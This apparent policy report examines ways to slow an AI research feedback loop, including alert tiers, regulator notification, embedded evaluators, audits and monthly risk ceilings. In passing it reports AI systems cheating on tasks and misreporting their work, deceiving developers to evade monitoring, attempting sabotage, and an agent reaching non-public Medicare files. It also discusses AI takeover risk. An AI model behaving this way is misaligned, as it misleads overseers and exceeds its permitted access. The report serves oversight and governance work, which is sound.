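# Measures short of a full halt for slowing AI-driven AI research

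## The research feedback loop and what it takes to slow it

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable current systems, now use those systems to write code, run experiments and help choose which ideas to try as they build the next ones. A research feedback loop exists when better AI systems speed up AI research and the faster research produces still better systems. This process is also called recursive self-improvement, and writers call a loop strong enough to produce years of progress in months an "intelligence explosion".

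A government or a company that saw early signs of such a loop could stop frontier development altogether. It could also require notification, bring in outside reviewers, freeze releases or internal use, cap the computing power used for training, reserve part of that power for other purposes, or restrict which AI systems may take part in research. Some of these smaller measures slow research, while others produce a record of it that people may or may not act on.

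### How the loop runs

A cycle begins when a company finishes training a model and deploys it internally, which can happen well before a public release or without one. Staff give the model tasks from capability research, which means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. The model might write training code or test a change to a learning algorithm on a small scale. Changes that work go into the next model, which staff can then give longer and harder tasks.

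Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can take the last step, putting an improved model back into research, almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The paper therefore concentrates on a loop that runs through software alone. Its authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

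Much of the loop already exists. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, and that by the company's own measure AI did 26 percent of its research work in August with only high-level human supervision. The best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They still cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. OpenAI says that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

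Full automation would greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them) to generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. They put a researcher's working day at roughly 500,000 tokens, so this compute could support an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

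### Whether the loop accelerates

A feedback loop does not necessarily accelerate progress. Chip design has long had such a loop, since better chips power better tools for designing chips. As a field uses up its easy ideas, each further gain takes more research, which can cancel out the growth in the research workforce. The returns to research effort, written r, measure this balance.

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for effective research labour, human or automated. Chan and colleagues use a formula from the economics of innovation:

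dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress extra labour brings, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation the researchers are software, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the formula makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, its growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1. The growth rate falls if r is below 1 and stays constant if r equals 1.

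Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues rely on, used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held and no other bottleneck appeared, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today in about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take five weeks.

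The estimates are uncertain, though. Their 90 percent intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The data also come from years in which compute grew fast. Some of the progress attributed to research labour may have come from the extra chips, in which case r is lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

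Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. Another is the supply of compute and data. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow that way. Some tasks may also resist automation and delay the rest, and the paper has only indirect evidence that fast enough automation elsewhere could compensate. Finally, some work takes calendar time however many researchers there are. A training run can last three months or more, although companies can keep improving the same model afterward.

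They judge overall that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. The measures short of a halt are meant for the period before that threshold, while people still do part of the research and frictions still slow it. Several of these measures, most obviously a limit on research compute, work by deliberately making a friction worse.

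### Alert tiers

Because r is so uncertain, a plan can tie its responses to observed signs of acceleration. It can do this with alert tiers, which are ordered warning levels, each with its own trigger and prescribed response. An intermediate response is an action required at a tier below the one that halts frontier development.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, sets out an early design in which the danger threshold is AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. The warning level is twice the 2020–23 pace, or three years' worth of progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The note adds a test of whether a model can carry out many research tasks on its own, in case acceleration is too sudden for that measurement to catch. Under this design, if either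 warning sign appears, the company should pause development unless it already has protective measures in place, such as security that would withstand a state attacker and an outside body that signs off on high-stakes decisions.

Under full automation, the gap between double and triple speed would be about three months, based on the formula above and the averaged estimates of Chan and colleagues. Forethought also has a quicker trigger, one year of progress within six months, for cases where AI is very likely the cause. By the same rough arithmetic, even that trigger would go off only when the pace was already close to triple. Under partial automation, acceleration would presumably be slower and the gap longer. Still, a tier that depends on looking back over many months of progress may not take effect until the event it was supposed to precede is already happening.

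The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a more intermediate response. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once an activity crossed its threshold, incentives would shift compute and talent from it to using existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Frontier development would continue with fewer resources.

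Company frameworks have tiers too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has two levels, High and, above it, Critical. It lists AI self-improvement among the capabilities it tracks because it could create new difficulties for human control. OpenAI commits not to deploy models past its thresholds until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on that version, notes that both levels trigger responses but that OpenAI had not yet specified the responses for Critical. For cyber capabilities, the High level requires security controls and, for external release, safeguards against misuse. The post interprets the framework as probably also requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale.

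The upper level came into use in 2026, for cyber capabilities rather than self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, says that the company's Astra model met the Critical cybersecurity threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. This would add a further gate, but the company was still writing the framework that would make it a rule.

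OpenAI has also proposed tiers for the whole industry. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's September plan for international standards, which includes shared measurements of progress towards self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. OpenAI did not intend the plan as a licensing system or mandatory approval of models. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, goes further and would let developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The criteria for the first threshold would centre on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

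The trigger is the weak point of OpenAI's proposal. The company favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make real progress in automated research without its perplexity values changing much. The same report adds that the published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and that the proposal leaves enforcement open.

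### A test for slowing

Knowing when a tier goes off does not settle whether its response will slow anything. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has a compact model that helps here. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out research speed as follows:

research speed = productivity of the research model × (research share × total compute)^research elasticity

The research model is whatever AI system the company uses in its research. A more capable model gets more done with the same compute. The research share is the fraction of the company's compute used for capability research. The rest serves customers or goes to safety research. Research elasticity measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute. At an elasticity of one half, quadrupling that compute doubles the speed.

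AI research produces more capable models, which raise research productivity and so speed up further research. This feedback also works in reverse. A company that loses research compute today slows down immediately, and it will lose some more speed next year because the model it uses for research will be weaker than it would otherwise have been.

The equation implies that a measure slows the loop directly only if it lowers one of these terms. A cap on compute lowers the total. A minimum share for customers or safety research lowers the research share if it is high enough to bind, and a rule that keeps the newest models out of research lowers productivity. The elasticity describes the research process itself, and a regulator has no obvious way to change it. A measure that lowers none of the terms can slow the loop only through the decisions it prompts. The clearest example is a duty to notify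 a regulator, which slows research only if someone reads the notice and orders a change.

By this test, the effects of OpenAI's tiers are mostly indirect. Security controls and misuse safeguards affect who can steal or abuse a model, but research inside the company can continue at full speed. They slow that research if the company withholds a model from its own researchers until the safeguards are ready, or if the safeguards use up compute. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. If capability research had half of the company's compute and the monitoring compute came entirely out of that half, research compute would fall by 40 percent. With an elasticity of one half, research would then slow by about 23 percent.

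The test also shows what an enforcer would have to observe under each rule. According to Gan, a rule on shares of compute would require seeing how a company classifies its compute, a rule on research models would require seeing which model its researchers use, and a limit on danger would require outside assessors to judge the danger itself.

### The scenario behind the numbers

Comparing measures in months requires inputs for the equation. Gan's scenario covers the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

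| Input | Value | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment taken from the AI Futures Project |
| Total compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption, close to the past trend in training compute |
| Research share | 50 percent, with 5 for safety research and 45 for customers | Assumption |
| Research elasticity | One half | Assumption |
| Productivity of the research model | 10 times higher at the end, for the same compute | Assumption |

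Over 18 months, compute grows eightfold, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast at an elasticity of one half. The tenfold rise in productivity raises that to about 28 times. Most of the acceleration comes from the feedback rather than the new chips, and nearly all of it comes late. Capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its range and only three months to cover the rest.

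Cuts in compute reduce speed less than proportionally. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that halving the research share leaves the speed at 71 percent of its former value for the same model and date. Over the whole period, the equation puts the end of the takeoff at about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is this small partly because total compute keeps growing, so a company that halves its share is back to its starting amount of research compute after six months. Gan makes the same point with a company that starts a year late. It can follow the full-speed path exactly, one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of the half it would have needed a year earlier.

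These inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project wrote in the week after the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", gives its takeoff figure "for the sake of example" and says that its authors are highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the numbers as a scenario. All three of Gan's papers are working papers that have not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output himself.

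At least one of the scenario's inputs may be quite inaccurate. Gan cites a frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the scenario. The 73 percent would include safety work and other internal uses, so it is not a research share, but it suggests that the real research share could be above half. Gan also reran the main results of the paper on risk ceilings with a takeoff period of 36 months, and all but one of the comparisons kept their direction. This is some reason to trust the ranking of measures more than the number of months given for each.

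The equation also leaves out training runs of fixed length and tasks that resist automation. It assumes that the feedback exists and how strong it is, so it cannot be used to determine whether r exceeds 1. It also assumes that companies obey whatever rule applies to them and that their compute grows at the same rate under every rule.

The research elasticity matters most for measures that work through compute, and it is closely related to the open question about experiments that Chan and colleagues discuss. If research depends on large experiments, the elasticity is high, a loop through software alone is less likely to run away, and cutting compute slows research a lot. If small experiments are enough, the loop is more dangerous and the same cuts slow it less. With the model refitted so that full speed still takes 18 months, halving the research share adds about two and a half months at an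 elasticity of one quarter and about five and a half at an elasticity of one. Better figures would have to come from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, because estimates of r depend on that split. These reports would also help to estimate the elasticity.

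## Mandatory notification of regulators

A government can require three kinds of notification. It can require companies to report incidents after something has gone wrong, or to report a set of indicators to the regulator at fixed intervals. It can also require a company to give notice before it takes an action, such as using a new model to do research, and to wait a set period before going ahead. Only the waiting period delays anything by itself, since the two kinds of report have an effect only through the decisions they lead to.

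### Notice with a waiting period

American merger law shows how mandatory notification with a waiting period works. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large merger must file with the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait 30 days before closing the deal (15 days for a cash tender offer). If the agencies request more documents during the wait, it usually extends until 30 days after the parties supply them. The agencies must still persuade a court to block the deal. If they do nothing, the deal can close when the period ends, so an agency without the staff to study its filings can only delay mergers, usually by 30 days.

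Drug regulation has a stronger form of mandatory notification. The US Food and Drug Administration has 30 days to examine a plan to test a new drug on people, and it can put the trial on hold without going to court. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts drug trials, where the regulator sees plans before and during testing, with AI, where most duties begin at release.

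A wait before internal deployment would keep a company's researchers on their older model, which would lower the productivity term in Gan's equation. A wait before a large training run would do less, because the company could use the same chips for experiments until the period ended. Under Gan's assumed inputs, a company at full speed covers about 1 percent of the capability range in the first 30 days of the takeoff period and about 25 percent in the last 30. A month's wait would therefore hold back far more research late in the takeoff, and the regulator would probably have a much bigger step in capability to assess then.

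The harder problem is deciding what the company must report. A merger has a closing date, but Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance without a moment that clearly counts as deployment. A workable rule would have to be tied to an event that leaves a record, such as the start of a training run above a set size or a decision to let AI systems launch training runs without human approval.

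Existing rules partly resemble this design, but none makes a company wait before using a model internally. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's identity, owners and contacts, but no information about its models. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold for systemic risk. Neither requirement starts a waiting period. A bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit deployment by developers that do not comply with it. But Kwon and Casper note that the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not apply to a model used only internally.

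### What the law requires now

California and New York have nearly identical statutes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York will enforce the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* from January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

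| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
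| Routine report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Model Reports, due when a model goes on the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

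Both states' incident deadlines apply only to severe events. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

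The reporting provisions of both laws let regulators review reports and pass them on, but not order a company to slow its research or stop using a model in it. California's office must review incident reports and may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office must also review them, and it may forward the summaries on internal use as well, which California's forwarding provision does not mention.

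Both states can impose fines. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives California's maximum as $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the summaries. The laws could slow research indirectly, because each requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. A company that promised to pause at some alert tier and then continued would be breaking the law, though the company decides what to promise.

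The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But restriction, withdrawal and recall concern the market, so they would do little about a model that a company never sells.

### Whether these rules reach internal research

Chan and colleagues claim that mandatory reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Kwon and Casper's comparison of the laws largely supports this claim. The American statutes cover internal use but name no indicators, while it is unclear whether the EU rules cover purely internal use.

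SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper object that neither law defines "extensively". The laws also require only summaries, not the underlying evaluation data, and give the regulator no independent way to check them. The company decides which modifications are large enough to require new disclosures, so a model could become much more capable over a month of daily fine-tuning and new tool connections without any single change requiring one.

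A larger gap for an early-warning system is that neither law requires companies to report how fast their research is going. The catastrophic risks the laws define involve weapons, serious crimes committed by an AI system without meaningful supervision, or a model's escape from control. A company whose research had doubled in speed would not have to report this unless it had linked the speedup to one of these outcomes in its own risk assessment.

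In the EU, the dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question, while Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most models in operational use inside a company. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use", and Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. But the recital also exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that an AI research assistant fits this exemption, and a regulator could reply that it doesn't, because the assistant is building the company's next product.

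Model Reports contain the detailed evaluation results, but for a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Regulators would also learn of serious incidents, which the Code requires signatories to report throughout a model's life.

### Indicators of research automation

The statutes lack a list of indicators, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 and rates how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the information would be.

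| Indicator | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage | High | Low to moderate |
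| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
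| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute among uses | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Actions that AI systems may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of the metrics they propose detect automation only after it has occurred. Test results on research tasks should change first, since a company can test a model before giving it any real work. But they are only a rough guide, because a high score does not show how much faster research will go.

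The division of compute looks like the best early sign from a company's operations. A company has to assign chips to its research agents before they can do much, so a shift towards running models internally, especially relative to serving customers, should show up before the research results do. Permissions could also change early, because AI systems can't legitimately launch training runs until the company authorises them. The yearly fall in compute needs measures progress directly but arrives late, since comparing one year with the next would span two thirds of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's scenario. The number of researchers could even point the wrong way, because people may become more valuable while AI still needs them for some of the work.

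That last problem affects every indicator on the list. If one task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, holds up everything else, the indicators could show heavy automation with little acceleration. Automating that final task could then speed research up enormously while the indicators barely moved.

For confidential reports to governments, Chan, Padarath and colleagues favour four indicators: AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, real subversion attempts, the division of compute, and compute as a share of research spending. The two compute indicators are the most directly relevant to acceleration, and companies already track most of the underlying data for their own planning and accounts. A rule meant for early warning would benefit from adding task results and permissions. It would also need to require reports more often than every three months. In Gan's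 scenario, AI crosses the upper half of the capability range in about three months, so one quarterly report could describe the halfway point and the next could describe the end.

Collecting the numbers does not settle which value should trigger an alert tier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the proposed metrics for lacking a clear point at which automation becomes excessive. It adds that Anthropic publishes several such measures but has not proposed thresholds at which they would trigger limits.

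*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends disclosure based on risk. It says developers should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of capabilities from AI-accelerated research, including risks they observe in models used only internally. Unlike most of the state incident rules, this duty would apply before anyone was harmed. It was one of the recommendations from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government.

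Clymer and colleagues argue that the notification duty should be in place by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. They describe this threshold as a communication tool rather than a trigger for action, and they set no deadline in days for "rapidly". They also say governments must be able to respond in time, which might require new legal powers.

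### The Medicare files

Disclosure can take months. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was not told until September 10, 84 days after the event.

The company took between 44 and 74 of the 84 days to discover the problem, depending on the day in August, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that part. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied from the day of discovery, the government would have heard 47 to 77 days after the event. California's 15-day rule might have made no difference, because a company that found the problem on August 31 could have waited until September 15.

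Neither state's definition of an incident clearly covers what happened. Access to confidential files would count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, because it is not a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss. The report would also have gone to an office in California or New York that had no duty to tell Australia.

The 84 days are close to the three months it takes to cross the upper half of the capability range in Gan's scenario. A company at the halfway point on June 18 would have covered roughly 95 percent of the range by the time the government heard. That figure depends on Gan's assumed inputs, and the incident concerned an agent's conduct rather than the speed of research. The comparison is also a stronger argument against incident reports than against periodic ones, because someone has to discover an intrusion before reporting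 it, whereas a company should know at any time how it is dividing its compute.

### The case for notification

Stronger measures depend on evidence that only the companies have. A government cannot set a sensible cap on research compute without knowing how much a company uses, or tie an alert tier to acceleration it cannot observe. Better estimates of the returns to research effort also require company data. Chan and colleagues add that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments need to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. On this view, a report does not slow research immediately, but it can lead a government to act sooner.

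Reporting requirements also impose little burden if the alarm turns out to be false. IFP recommends that Congress legislate for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. It argues that early measures should have few downsides or bring other benefits, even if research automation and its risks prove unlikely. It also worries that without early measures, a visible failure could lead to hasty ones, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

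The weakness here is that the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. The temptation would presumably be stronger if the figures triggered a cap or a freeze, which could make them less reliable. Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the regulator still has to find out that a statement was false, and employees may be the only people who can tell it. California protects employees who come forward, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. Independent auditors could check some of the figures, as they already do for benchmarks.

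Waiting periods are harder to justify than reports because they burden companies more. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, but a company that waits 30 days to use a harmless model loses a month of that model's work. Waiting periods are therefore better suited to a few large steps above an alert threshold. Routine reports below the threshold can show regulators when a company is close to it.

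## Outside review, risk ceilings and limits on capability gains

Notification gives a regulator only the company's own account of its research. An outside reviewer can compare that account with what happens inside the company. Some reviewers can only read, test and report, and the company decides what to do about their findings. Others can hold a model or a training run until they are satisfied. A hold slows the research feedback loop directly if it keeps a new model out of research. Notification and review without the power to hold work slow the loop only if someone acts on the information they provide.

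### Reviewers inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to the idea in a September 2026 essay. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic followed through in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds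 that staff may share other information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Because the evaluators work at the company, they can notice a problem without waiting for a scheduled report.

If METR finds something wrong, it can publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms cover access and publication but do not let METR stop a training run or keep a model out of Anthropic's research, so Anthropic still decides whether work continues.

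METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building two lower tiers of access. In the lowest, an evaluator does a narrow review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

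The main benefit for early warning is that outside evaluators can check the company's figures. Anthropic has said publicly that information about its compute and training is commercially sensitive, and Infobae reports that this is one reason it gives evaluators deep access instead of publishing everything. That information would reveal a shift of compute towards capability research. Excluding model architecture leaves a gap, though, because a better architecture is one way for research to speed up.

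Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But American bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and banks do not choose their examiners. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and had sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring embedded auditors or supervisors at certain companies. A requirement would at least stop the arrangement from depending on a company's goodwill.

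Six evaluators may also be far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will receive documents as fast as employees do while designing their own tests, so they will leave much unread. He wants their number to grow with the models' capabilities. The problem would get worse as more AI research is automated, because AI systems could soon produce more work than any human team could read.

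AI could help the reviewers too. The AI Futures Project suggests AI auditors would be especially good at protecting trade secrets, since people can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards. But the best available auditor may be the audited company's own model, and the reviewers would then need reason to believe it reports honestly on related models.

### Periodic reports and audits

METR also reviews companies from outside. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers February and March of that year. The AI Futures Project describes METR's access for the report as high-level, with companies answering questions or METR running benchmarks. The answers can be informative. Chan and colleagues, for example, cite the report for statements by OpenAI and Google that their staff use AI in almost all of their technical work. The report does not quantify the risk, and the companies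 decide what to do about it.

It also appeared about two months after the period it covers. In Gan's scenario, a company halfway through the capability range gets through the next quarter of that range in about the same time.

Illinois's SB 315, which provides for annual audits, is among the transparency bills that The Decoder lists Anthropic as having supported, along with those in California and New York. A yearly schedule suits a company whose research changes slowly. On the path Gan assumes, however, a company audited six months into the takeoff period would be a tenth of the way through the capability range, and it would be reaching the end by the next audit. Work continues during an audit, and a bad result slows research only if a penalty or an order follows.

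The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also relies on outside checks. UA.News describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that it is voluntary. An auditor who found a serious problem would therefore have no legal power to stop the work, and the company would decide whether to continue.

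### Reviews that can hold work

None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop anything. Proposals to give outsiders that power differ mainly in whether it would apply at release, at internal deployment or during training.

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, which The Decoder lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. Based on the results, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft to pass inspection. But if the agency's authority began only at release, the company could still use a blocked model to build the next one.

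A review before internal deployment, which Chan and colleagues also raise, would slow the loop directly, because researchers would keep using the older model until the reviewers had finished, and for longer if the finding was negative. If qualified reviewers were scarce, models would have to wait for review, which would slow research even if every model eventually passed. Chan and colleagues would reserve the stronger auditing requirements for companies at the frontier of automated research or above some capability threshold, which would shorten the wait.

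In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs, which would place the check even earlier. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A failed case would stop training before the new model was finished, but the process would count as outside review only if someone outside OpenAI could reject the case.

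Forethought's plan calls for outside sign-off on any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, through a process the public could follow. This is meant to improve decisions and to reassure rival companies, which might take more risks if they suspected that a competitor was racing ahead.

All of these gates need a standard for refusing approval. A reviewer could demand particular safeguards, or judge directly whether the company's work is too dangerous to continue at its current speed.

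### A ceiling on monthly risk

A risk ceiling is a numerical limit on the estimated risk from a company's operations. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government appoint several third-party assessors and give each of them employee-level access to the frontier companies. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's planned operations for a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible takeover by AI. The official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with each assessor's weight the same for every company. In the project's example, companies must stay below 1 percent a month.

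The estimates have to be made in advance, because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe afterwards. They also have to cover the company's whole operation, not just a finished model, because new algorithms and stronger systems could appear during the period.

The 1 percent comes from a worked example. The project supposes that a takeoff period at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. With the ceiling in place, it supposes, the United States could reduce that chance to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If p is the risk in each and all of them carry the same risk, then the chance of getting through safely is

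(1 − p)^54 = 0.60

which gives p = 0.94 percent, or roughly 1 percent. The same sum puts the average at full speed at about 2.5 percent, so the ceiling would remove a little over 60 percent of the monthly risk.

Every input to this calculation is a judgment. The calculation assumes that the takeoff still lasts 18 months, but a ceiling that slowed progress would lengthen it. Over 30 months there would be 90 company-months, and a total of 40 percent would then allow only about 0.57 percent in each. However, the project expects less danger early in the takeoff, so it would set the maximum above the average.

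One percent a month is a very high risk by ordinary standards. The project acknowledges that the FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It based the one percent figure on what the United States could achieve alone if China did not regulate, and would change it if China also regulated or sped up.

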